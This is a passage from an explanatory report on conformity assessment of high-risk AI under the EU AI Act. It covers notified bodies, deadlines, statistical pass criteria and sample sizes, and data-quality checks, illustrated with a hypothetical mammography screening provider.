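| Point 4.4 | Further evidence and further tests | Yes |
| Point 4.5 | Access to the model as a last resort | Yes |
| Point 4.6 | Decision and certificate | Only the last paragraph, on retraining |
| Point 4.7 | Changes to a certified system | No |
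| Point 5 | Surveillance of the quality management system | Yes, since the 2026 amendment |

The powers to test therefore carry over, but the certificate is issued under the product's own law. Tarnwick can also build the AI Act's quality management rules into the quality system it needs as a medical device maker, so it doesn't have to run two systems.

This route would have had a fair chance of catching Tarnwick's failing model. An assessor with access to the test data could have noticed that all 300 cancers came from new scanners and asked for a test on older ones, which would have shown a sensitivity of around 66%. The Act sets no minimum sensitivity, but Article 9 requires testing against a threshold fixed beforehand. Tarnwick had fixed its own at 70%, so the assessor could have rejected the model on that basis. The hospitals' 75% would not have counted. If Tarnwick had set its threshold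 at 65%, the assessor would have had to argue that 65% was inappropriate for cancer screening.

A notified body isn't always necessary on this route either. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, and the AI alone doesn't oblige the manufacturer to use a third party. But the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These two rules are in some tension, and together they seem to mean that the option exists in law but manufacturers can't use it until the missing standards are available.

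Some products may have to meet fewer of the AI Act's requirements. By 2 August 2027 the Commission has to specify where a product law already gives equivalent protection, so that parts of the Act need not also apply. The amendment forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection.

### The AI Office as assessor

The 2026 amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office a role in testing before sale. The Office now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, when the same company or group makes both the model and the system. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and systems that law enforcement authorities provide. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

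Under Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for conformity assessments and tests of these systems if they are high-risk and need a third-party assessment. The Commission must entrust this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and can withdraw the task with immediate effect if a body performs badly. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly.

Few systems are likely to qualify, since most high-risk uses don't require third-party assessment. One candidate would be a tool that recognises customers' emotions from their voices, sold by the company that built the underlying model. For such a provider, the main change is probably that the Commission, rather than the provider, chooses the assessor. This removes part of the incentive problem described above, though the provider still pays for the assessment.

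*Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the European AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, had pre-market conformity assessment on its agenda on 17 September 2026. But the AI Office will need people who can judge whether a notified body has tested a system properly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the EU's evaluation unit at 36 in July, days before the Commission also gained the power to demand access to frontier models.

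### Dates and assessors

The start date for the uses in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start date for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that late standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made compliance more of a burden than expected.

Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without a new assessment until it significantly changes the design. A screening program launched in July 2028 could remain on sale for years without going through the AI Act's conformity assessment, although the law on medical devices would still apply to it. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply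 by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares companies from reassessing everything at once, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and avoid improving the design afterwards.

Notified bodies must be in place before the deadlines. A candidate applies to an authority in its own country and lists the activities and types of AI system for which it claims to be competent. It must be independent of the providers it assesses and of their competitors, may not do consultancy that conflicts with this independence, and needs permanent access to staff who know the relevant kinds of AI and data. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the candidate has an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence. The Commission must publish a list of the designated bodies and what each may assess, so a provider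 can check whether any of them can assess its product.

Bodies that already assess medical devices or other regulated products may assess high-risk AI in those products under their existing designation for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This applies only if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence against the AI Act's criteria. The bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and one application can cover several product laws.

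The 18 months end about half a year before the rules for regulated products begin, so the transition helps providers who want an early assessment. Other providers depend on how many applications the authorities can process between January and August 2028. If many bodies apply at the last moment, a manufacturer like Tarnwick could have a finished product and a complete file but no body authorised to assess them. The 18-month limit appears in the regulation's explanatory recitals, while the amended article contains only the deadline for applying, so a body with a pending application might argue that it can continue after the 18 months.

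### Should outsiders test more of these systems?

In seven of the eight areas of Annex III, the provider chooses the metrics, the threshold and the test data, runs the test and decides whether the system has passed. This includes software that ranks job applicants, grades students or helps decide asylum claims. The Tarnwick case showed how an honest company can get this wrong, and a dishonest one could do so more easily. The people affected also can't easily spot a mistake. Unlike a woman whose cancer was missed, who may eventually find out, a rejected applicant will rarely learn that the software ranks people like them too low.

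The shortage of assessors is the best argument for self-assessment, at least for now. If the Act had required notified bodies to assess every CV sorter and credit-scoring program, providers would have had to wait for assessors who in many cases had not yet been designated. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend all or part of Annex VII to the other seven areas. Lawmakers evidently had the shortage in mind, because the Commission must consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity, as well as how well internal control works. The shortage is a reason to delay outside testing, but it doesn't show that outside testing is unnecessary.

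Cost is harder to judge. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in added compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. The estimate covers compliance in general, so it doesn't show how much an independent test would add. Even the lower figure may strain a small company with one product. For a large company that sells hiring software to thousands of employers, the cost of a test would be trivial relative to the number of people affected. Cost is therefore a much better reason to exempt some providers than to exempt whole areas of use.

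Defenders of self-assessment can also point to enforcement after sale. Authorities can demand the technical documentation and logs, and can order a system off the market. Breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Because the provider has signed a declaration, it can't shift the blame to an assessor. These are real incentives to test honestly, but they only work if someone is likely to check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement. National authorities, which have their own budgets, will supervise most high-risk systems. Surveillance also begins after a system is in use, and by then a recruitment system may have sorted many CVs.

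Self-assessment looks defensible as a starting point but rather weak as a permanent arrangement for hiring, credit or asylum. The words "or parts thereof" in Article 43(6) suggest that the Commission could require only an outside test for one of these uses and let the provider assess its own quality management system. This would be cheaper than the full procedure. The Commission would first need to know how well self-assessment works, and providers' own files are poor evidence of that. Market surveillance authorities could supply better evidence by testing a random sample of self-assessed CV sorters and publishing how many failed to reach the accuracy stated in their own instructions.

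## How is it decided that a system passes?

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to fix their thresholds before they test, but it doesn't specify how many cases to test or how to allow for chance. The hospitals in the Tarnwick example want a sensitivity of at least 75%, which means finding at least 300 cancers in a test with 400. A model with a true sensitivity of 74% would still reach 300 by chance about a third of the time, and a model with a true sensitivity of 76% would fall short about 30% of the time.

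Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that a pass is meaningful only if the tester has a definition of the application domain precise enough for random sampling, minimum performance requirements based on a risk analysis, and a statistically valid test on independent random samples. TÜV AUSTRIA, where Doms works, built its audit catalogue around these elements, and Schweighofer and colleagues describe how its auditors apply them.

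### Defining the application domain

Nessler and colleagues compare a learned model to a knife trained on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. The knife squashes bent cucumbers and fails on one variety of apple. They write that the useful question is how often it fails when someone prepares a meal in a private kitchen in Europe. The rate would probably differ in restaurant kitchens, or in private kitchens in China, so a failure rate means little until someone specifies the kitchens.

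Nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of all mammograms, so the definition describes in words how someone could collect one random case at a time. TÜV AUSTRIA's version has three parts. For Tarnwick, the first part might specify that the images come from routine screening of women aged 50 to 69 at the hospital group. The second would list technical conditions, such as the scanner models and the resolution. The third would give the sampling procedure, such as listing all examinations from one year and picking from them with a random number generator.

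A text like this leaves room for interpretation. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore borrow a test from product liability law, where courts ask what an average consumer would expect. The auditor asks how an average informed user would understand the domain. This test is less exact than a formula, but any radiologist would see that "routine screening" excludes women who come in because they have found a lump.

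The sampling procedure also determines what a score means. Schweighofer and colleagues describe software that checks painted metal parts for scratches, where 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. Software that gets every blue part right and every red part wrong would score 80% on a simple random sample, but only 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines two testers of a program that distinguishes dogs from cats. The program classifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs correctly, and its maker has promised 90% overall. The tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94%, while the one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. At the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the program scores 90.7%.

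The word "representative" in Article 10 of the Act therefore has to refer to a sampling procedure. A tester can match a dataset to the hospitals' patients by age, breast density and scanner, and the dataset may still differ from them in some unrecorded way, such as how a particular radiographer positions the breast. Random selection gives every case a known chance of entering the sample, and the calculations below depend on those chances. Nessler and colleagues call the term "sufficiently representative" meaningless for a test set unless someone drew the set at random from a well-defined distribution after training had finished. Requiring the draw to come after training seems slightly too strict, since a sample that an outsider drew earlier and locked away would work as well, but it does help keep test cases away from the developers.

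Some typical findings from TÜV AUSTRIA's audits concern the domain. For instance, some providers intend to sell across Europe but train and test only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Others use image filters to imitate certain operating conditions instead of collecting images under them.

### Setting the minimum

In most engineering, according to Nessler and colleagues, a risk analyst takes the likelihood of a failure as given. With a learned model, the analyst instead chooses a tolerable likelihood, which the model then has to achieve. The hospitals might have set their 75% this way. Suppose they screen 40,000 women a year, of whom about 400 have cancer. Their doctors currently miss about 100 of these cancers, and the hospitals refuse to miss more, so the minimum sensitivity is 75%. Their clinics can re-examine about 4,000 healthy women a year, roughly 10% of those screened,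 so the minimum specificity is 90%.

Other products have quite different thresholds. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, applied a similar procedure to two industrial systems. One estimates the free deck space on oil platforms from photographs, and its estimates had to fall within an expert's range on at least 70% of the images. The other detects credit card fraud and had to catch at least 98% of it. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors qualitatively assess some requirements that have no natural threshold, such as a user's ability to intervene.

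*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate and that a tester only check whether a system meets it. The paper compares this to setting a speed limit, which also implies a number of accidents that society will tolerate. It points out that the AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute, do not specify an acceptable failure rate. Under the proposal, Tarnwick could not have set its own minimum sensitivity of 70% in its test plan when the hospitals needed 75%. However, an authority would need to set a separate rate for each use and could expect a long argument about each one.

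### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a buyer wants to be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below 1%. The tester first assumes that the system just misses this target, with an error rate of exactly 1%. Each independent random case then has a 99% chance of being handled correctly, and the probability of handling *n* cases in a row correctly is 0.99^n. This is just over 0.05 for 298 cases and just under 0.05 for 299. The tester can therefore pass a system that handles 299 cases without an error, because a system with a 1% error rate would do so less than one time in twenty, and a worse system even less often.

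For a limit p₀, the number of clean cases is

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀)

which is roughly 3 divided by p₀. A limit of 5% needs 59 clean cases, a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000. Lower confidence is cheaper. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with programs that learn by trial and error, uses a limit of 5% at 90% confidence and needs only about 45 clean runs.

The 95% describes the procedure and means that a system at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The share of passing systems that are good enough need not be 95%, because it also depends on how many bad systems providers submit. If a laboratory received only bad systems, that share would be zero.

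A tester who allows some errors needs more cases. If the system may make up to *c* errors, the tester adds up the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *c* errors at the limit, and picks *n* so that the total stays below 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to c) C(n, i) · p₀^i · (1 − p₀)^(n − i) ≤ 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* cases go wrong. For a limit of 1%, the formula gives the numbers below. The last column shows how a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fare.

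| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a system with a true error rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |
| 17 | about 2,600 | 89% |

The top row shows the provider's risk. The smallest test protects the buyer as well as the largest does, but it rejects a system with half the permitted error rate almost four times out of five. A system with an error rate of 0.1% would fail it 26% of the time. A system would need an error rate of about one in 5,800 to have a 95% chance of passing. Providers therefore have a reason to pay for larger tests, at least if their product is good.

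Wiesbrock gives a formula for a test that keeps both risks small:

n ≥ (a·√(p(1 − p)) + b·√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here *p* is the error rate the provider expects, and *a* and *b* are values from the normal distribution that reflect the two risks. *a* is 1.28 for a 10% risk that a good system fails, and *b* is 1.64 for a 5% risk that a system at the limit passes. If Tarnwick expects a sensitivity of 81% against the required 75%, the laboratory needs about 410 cancers. For an expected specificity of 93% against the required 90%, it needs about 750 healthy women. A simple random sample would have to include about 41,000 women to contain 410 cancers, so the laboratory would draw the two groups separately, at random within each. It can do this because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the ratio between the groups.

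The pass mark also has to be higher than the requirement. To show with 95% confidence that the sensitivity exceeds 75%, the software would have to find at least 315 of 400 cancers, or 79%. Schweighofer and colleagues give an example with a required accuracy of 90%. A system that gets 94 of 100 cases right doesn't pass, because a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. With 188 of 200 right, the measured accuracy is the same, but that chance is 3.2%, so the system passes. The provider has to prove that the system meets the requirement, so failing the smaller test shows only that there was too little evidence.

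Testers often report a margin of error instead of a pass or fail, but the usual formula for it is unreliable on small tests. If a system makes no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the true error rate may be higher. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests of language models and found that on 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is older than the Bayesian methods and more accurate on small samples than the usual formula. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also reports good results for Wilson and for one Bayesian method. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact method, which the table uses, too cautious. They are probably right for comparing language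 models, but a certifier may prefer the caution because the exact method guarantees that a system at the limit passes no more than 5% of the time.

Albertini and colleagues calculate an index by dividing the distance between the average performance and the limit by the distance between the average and the lower end of its interval. An index above 1 means that the whole interval is above the limit, and they call anything above 2 excellent. But the interval shrinks as the sample grows, so testing four times as many cases would roughly double the index of an unchanged system. A buyer could easily think a system is better when it was only tested on more cases.

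### Trying again

A system exactly at the 1% limit has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test. If the provider may try five times, each time with fresh cases, the system has about a 22% chance of passing at least once. A system with a true error rate of 2% would have only about a 1% chance in five attempts. Retries therefore mostly help borderline systems, and those are the systems providers would be most tempted to test again. Notified bodies have to tell each other about refusals, but a provider that assesses its own system can repeat a test in private.

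Extending a test has a similar effect. Suppose a tester plans 299 cases, sees one error and continues to 473, the number that allows one error. A system at the limit then has two chances to pass, with a combined probability of about 7.6%. *CORE-RL* recommends adding cases only while a pass still looks feasible. This can save a lot of testing, provided that the tester plans the stages beforehand and makes each strict enough to keep the combined probability at 5%.

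One remedy for repeated attempts is to divide the 5% among them. With five attempts at 1% each, a clean test needs 459 cases instead of 299. Schweighofer and colleagues propose two more flexible methods for companies that keep updating a certified model. In fixed sequence testing, each new version is tested at the full 5%, but the series ends at the first failure. In the fallback procedure, each version gets a share of the 5%, and if it passes, its share is added to the next version's. With five equal shares, the first version would need 459 clean cases, and the second would need 390 if the first passed and 459 if it failed. These methods limit the chance that any bad version in the series passes. However, someone has to count the attempts, and a provider can evade all of these methods by not reporting its failures.

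Each new attempt at a test also needs new cases. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because information about the cases would eventually reach the developers. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on datasets their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping the cases secret stops developers from training on them, which may be enough for comparing models. But developers learn a little about the hidden cases from every score, and a developer who submits many versions can keep the one that happens to do well on those cases.

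### Several requirements, subgroups and related cases

Products usually have to meet more than one requirement. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of requirements. With ten requirements, each gets 0.5%, and a test with no failures needs 528 cases to show that a system meets a 1% limit. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, which makes sense if the certificate lists ten separate findings. If the certificate states only that the system meets all ten, the correction is stricter than necessary. Even without the correction, a system that misses one requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that requirement, however many other tests there are.

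The provider faces the risk that a good system will fail. A system with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35% chance of passing them all. Using a larger sample is the honest way to improve those odds.

Applying the error limit to each subgroup can multiply the sample size. Wiesbrock describes a system that has to detect people on railway tracks and may miss at most one in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases, but dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system roughly meets the overall requirement while missing dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Applying the limit to each group prevents this. For a 1% limit and four age groups, that means 299 cases without an error per group, or 1,196 in all. If one group made up 5% of patients, a simple random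 sample would need almost 6,000 cases to include 299 from that group, so sampling each group separately takes far fewer cases. The tester can then weight the groups by their true shares to get an overall figure.

All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent. Four images of the same woman are not independent, because whatever makes one image difficult, such as dense tissue, often affects the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per patient and ρ measures how similar the results for one patient are, from 0 to 1. With four images per patient and a ρ of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, and the tester needs about 748 images from 187 women to replace 299 independent ones. If ρ is 1, extra images add nothing and the tester needs 299 women. When the tester has no good estimate of ρ, it is safest to count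 patients, not images.

Tests of language models have the same problem when several questions refer to one text, or when the tester asks a model the same question repeatedly. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, the correct standard error can be more than three times the one people usually report. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, 900 answers would then give less precision than 100 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends calculating intervals from this smaller, effective sample size. Bowyer and colleagues warn that the standard correction for related questions is unreliable on small tests. In a NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) model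 the whole test explicitly, which also gives an estimate of each question's difficulty.

### Did Europe give up on guarantees?

Nessler and colleagues wrote their paper to attack the draft AI Act and the standards that CEN and CENELEC were preparing. They argued that both were based on the view that functional guarantees for AI are unrealistic and too complex. The draft, they wrote, required a huge amount of documentation but no testable level of quality. They considered it naive at best to create a "false illusion of trust in insufficiently assessed AI systems". In a position paper on the Act, TÜV Austria (2023) likewise demanded that statistical testing be the binding core of conformity assessment.

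TÜV AUSTRIA sells this kind of assessment, and Nessler and colleagues describe its certificate as the only one on the market that covers the quality of the final product. Their argument therefore deserves a careful check, but the statistics are standard and sound. Nessler and colleagues go too far when they claim that a trustworthy system differs from a careless one only in how precisely its domain is defined and in statistical testing on that domain. The white paper that all three later co-wrote with Schweighofer calls it an illusion that performance tests alone are enough.

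Part of the criticism still applies to the Act as adopted, even though Article 9 requires thresholds. A provider could set a threshold of 75% correct, test 20 cases, get 15 right and report a pass. An authority that objected would have to argue that the test was not appropriate. It is harder to judge whether the criticism also applies to the standards, because the one on accuracy has not been published. That standard could fix much of the problem without setting any error rates, by requiring a sampling procedure, a confidence level and a record of all attempts.

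One reply is that some domains can't be sampled. Tarnwick's laboratory can draw mammograms from an archive, but no archive holds every situation that a driverless train might meet. TÜV Austria's *Trusted AI* scheme avoids the hardest cases by accepting only supervised learning. Wiesbrock instead models the domain. Experts list what can occur, such as types of track, signals, weather and people, and estimate how common each is. They also describe dependencies, for instance that there are fewer pedestrians in the rain. From this, an algorithm calculates the probability of every combination, and the tester draws test situations according to those probabilities, often for a simulator. Testers can also use the model to reweight old results.

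This makes the assumptions visible, so a railway company can dispute them, but the result is only as reliable as the experts' estimates. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can realistically divide a domain finely enough for the failure rate to be uniform within each part, but argues that a rough model is still better than none. That seems right for comparing two versions of a system, but for a guarantee, a mistake in the model could matter more than the sampling error the tester calculated. Conditions may also change after the test, a problem that Nessler and colleagues describe as unsolved for certification.

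Their method has a further limit with chatbots. A tester can sample typical opening questions and count the bad answers, but users who don't get what they want rephrase the question and try again. Nessler and colleagues accept that testers can't predict from random prompts what a determined user will find.

### Rare harms and disputed answers

The strongest practical objection is that rare harms are hard to test for. Aviation rules allow a critical function to fail at most once in a billion hours. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a mathematical proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs, the tester needs to sample only the rest, and three million runs are enough. This works only for programs whose correct behaviour someone can define exactly, which rules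 out cancer detection.

Levy and Perl nevertheless use the one-in-a-billion figure for an automatic braking system. They suggest calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. At their 99% confidence level, this requires more than 2 × 10^18 cases, far more than anyone could run. Their test, RoMA, adds random disturbances to an image and records the model's confidence in the most likely wrong answer each time. It then estimates the chance of a failure by fitting a normal curve to these values, rather than by counting failures alone. On small networks, the estimates came within 1% of exact calculations. But a chance of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, where a few thousand samples can't show whether the curve still fits.

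In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates when sampling stops being useful for detecting harmful answers from language models. Kaur compares an elevated rate of harm with half that rate. If the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. If the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't cut those odds in half. Kaur proposes searching for failures deliberately instead. One attempt with a search that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 random prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. Those percentages are illustrative and would have to be measured for a real search method. A search also can't show how often ordinary users will encounter a failure.

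For most of the uses in Annex III, though, nobody expects an error rate as low as one in a billion. Testing against an error limit of 1% or 5% takes a few hundred or a few thousand cases, and a company that sells CV-sorting software often has access to many more. Sample size is therefore a poor reason to leave statistical requirements out of the standards for hiring or credit. Cost per case can be a better reason, since each cancer in Tarnwick's test needs a biopsy.

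Disputed reference answers are a more serious obstacle for such systems. If 1% of the reference answers in the test set are wrong, a perfect system will appear to err in 1% of cases and will pass the 299-case test only about 5% of the time. The error rate of the reference answers therefore has to be well below the limit set for the system. Experts can review the cases where the system and the reference disagree, but if they review only those, they will correct mistakes that count against the system and miss cases where both give the same wrong answer. Where several answers are acceptable, the tester can accept a range, as in the test of the deck-space software.

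For a CV sorter, even a range is hard to justify, because employers never find out how well most rejected applicants would have done the job. A tester can compare the software's decisions with those of experienced recruiters. If they agree on all 299 CVs in a random sample, the tester can be 95% confident that they would disagree on less than 1% of CVs overall. Testing more CVs this way wouldn't show whether the recruiters were right.

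## How are the training, validation and test data examined?

A faulty dataset can produce a good test score. Suppose Tarnwick's test data include 1,000 women with cancer, but the radiologists who labelled the images overlooked 100 subtle tumours and recorded those women as healthy. The same radiologists labelled the training data, so the software has learned to ignore subtle tumours. It flags 720 of the 900 recorded cancers and none of the other 100. Tarnwick would report a sensitivity of 80%, although the true figure is 72%, which is too low for the hospitals. If another program did find the 100 subtle tumours, Tarnwick would count them as false alarms.

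More test cases wouldn't reveal the problem if the same radiologists labelled them. Someone has to examine the data directly, for example by looking up which of the women labelled healthy were diagnosed with cancer soon afterwards.

Schweighofer and colleagues describe a similar fault in a model that identifies birds by their calls. If the recordings of each species come from a different source, and each source uses its own audio format, the model can learn to recognise the formats. It would still do well on test recordings from the same sources, but it could fail in use, when all the recordings arrive in one format.

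### What Article 10 requires of the data

Article 10 of the AI Act sets the same quality criteria for training, validation and test data. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page also lists what a provider's data practices must cover, including the origin of the data, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, and preparation such as labelling and cleaning. The provider must also state what it assumes the data measure. For a CV sorter trained on past hiring decisions, an honest statement would be that the data record whom recruiters chose, which may differ from who would have done the job well.

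The provider must also identify gaps in the data and work out how to close them. When checking for biases, it must pay particular attention to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. For example, if an employer interviews only the people a CV sorter ranks highly, the next round of training data will contain no evidence about anyone else.

The article requires data free of errors but doesn't mention labels. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, shows that the data sets include their labels. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible", which doesn't set a maximum share of wrong labels.

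A provider may meet the criteria with each data set individually or with a combination of them, and this wording could cause trouble. Combining data sets makes sense for training, since images from two hospitals may together cover all the scanners in use. But a provider might argue that older scanners only need to appear in the training data, and then the test could not measure how the software performs on them. An assessor should reject that argument, though the wording leaves some room for it.

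### Turning data quality into numbers

The main international standard for measuring such properties is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), the second part of the ISO/IEC 5259 series. It covers 23 characteristics, from accuracy to timeliness, and lets the organisation choose which to measure and what result to accept. The series also has a part on managing data quality (CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2025)) and a framework for the process (CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025)). Checking against these two parts is closer to an audit than to a test.

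For most of the measures, the tester divides the number of items that meet a requirement by the number of items it applies to. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* that hardly anyone uses these measures, because the standards often don't explain how to decide whether an item meets the requirement. They wrote software for 20 measures, thirteen of which need something to compare the data with, such as a clean reference dataset or a limit set by an expert. The other seven need only the data. They classify the standard's own measure of representativeness as impossible to automate because it requires an expert's judgement.

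The table gives a simple measure for each of six checks. The third column names the closest measure in the standard, whose exact formula may differ.

| Check | How to calculate it | Related measure in ISO/IEC 5259-2 | What the tester needs besides the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and legal basis | Records with a documented source and permission for this use ÷ all records | Audited records | Nothing, if the dataset stores this information |
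| Coverage of the application domain | 1 − half the sum of the differences between each category's share of the data and its share of the population | Distribution of data values | Statistics on the population |
| Label accuracy | Labels that experts confirm ÷ labels they re-examine | Semantic data accuracy | Correct answers from another source |
| Leakage | Test patients who also appear in the training data ÷ all test patients | Sample independency | Patient identifiers, or a method for comparing images |
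| Missing groups | A group's share of the data ÷ its share of the population | Value occurrence completeness | Statistics on each group |
| Age | Records newer than a chosen limit ÷ all records | Record currentness | An expert's view of the limit |

ISO/IEC 5259-2 has been a European standard since June 2025, but EVS (2025) does not link it to any EU law, so using it does not give a presumption of conformity with Article 10. Two European drafts are meant to fill this gap. The dataset draft (prEN 18284) will provide metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to its project page, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*. The bias draft (prEN 18283) covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives November 2026 as its release date as a draft standard. The Commission requested the bias draft to support the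 Act's data rules, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*.

Davenport (2025), head of the working group that writes both drafts, outlined them as they stood in June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The dataset draft covered data from planning to retirement, with separate chapters for raw data and labels. It also addressed the "semantic independence of testing data", which presumably means that test cases shouldn't repeat training cases in a different form. For measures of bias, Davenport wrote "help welcomed".

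### Origin and coverage

For each batch of images, the tester asks who collected it, when, on which machines and for what purpose. A hospital takes mammograms to treat patients, so Tarnwick needs a separate legal basis to develop a product with them. The answers also help with later checks, because a tester who doesn't know where images came from can't easily tell whether two batches overlap. A high ratio of documented records can mislead, because even if 96% have a documented source, the other 4% might include every image from an older scanner.

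Suppose that 60% of the hospital group's examinations come from newer scanners and 40% from older ones, while all of Tarnwick's test images come from newer ones. The share for each scanner type differs by 0.4. Half the sum of these differences is 0.4, so the coverage score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The hospitals can supply their shares without handing over any patient records. More generally, *Data Quality Assessment* (2024) states that summary statistics of the reference data are often enough to check representativeness.

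But a perfect score doesn't prove the coverage is good. The data could match the population in age and scanner type and still contain no older women examined on older scanners. The tester should compare combinations that might matter, but there are soon too many to compare them all, which is one more reason to draw test data at random.

A definition quoted in *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) calls data representative if they contain key characteristics in proportions similar to the population's. This definition is too strict for training data. Where one woman in a hundred has cancer, developers usually add extra cancer cases so that the model has enough examples to learn from. For training data, it is more useful to require a minimum number of cases for each important condition.

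### Labels

The direct way to check labels is to have experts re-examine a random sample without seeing the original answers. Overall accuracy can be high even when the most important labels are unreliable. If 100 of 10,000 women have cancer and the only errors are ten cancers labelled "healthy", 99.9% of the labels are correct, but a tenth of the cancers are missed. A random sample of 500 labels has only about a 40% chance of including at least one of those ten errors. The tester should therefore calculate accuracy separately for each label and look for errors where they are likely, such as in the records of women who later started cancer treatment.

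Automated checks differ greatly in what they can find. Jung and colleagues took a table of 1,000 hospital records and, in one experiment, replaced half of the values in most text columns with other values from the same column. The score from a check that each value was permitted fell by only 0.004. The score from a language model's check, which assessed each value in the context of its record, fell by 0.567. A wrong cancer label is the same kind of error, because "healthy" is a permitted value even when it is wrong for the woman in that record.

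Wrong labels are common even in well-known datasets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in the test sets of ten popular datasets and paid people to check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Label quality may also differ by gender and age. *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (2024) mentions research that found notable gaps of this kind in public datasets, so it makes sense to compare label accuracy between groups.

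Performance tests detect such faults poorly. In another experiment, Jung and colleagues trained a model on clean, synthetic records to predict which patients would fall, then damaged the test records. They deleted values, mixed up risk categories, misspelled diagnoses and made some patients 100 years younger. With 5% of the cells wrong in the affected columns, the model's AUC fell only from 0.879 to 0.868. A tester who saw only the second figure would have no reason to suspect these errors. With half of the cells wrong, the AUC was still 0.776. The experiment left the correct answers (the labels) intact, so it shows only the effect of bad inputs.

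The software learns what correct data look like from a reference dataset, so, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, it accepts any wrong value that also occurs there. If Tarnwick's own radiologists had labelled the reference dataset, it would contain the same overlooked tumours.

### Leakage

Leakage gives a model information during development or testing that it won't have in real use. The most common example is a test case that also appears in the training data. This can easily happen with medical data, because one patient usually has several images, which can end up in both sets.

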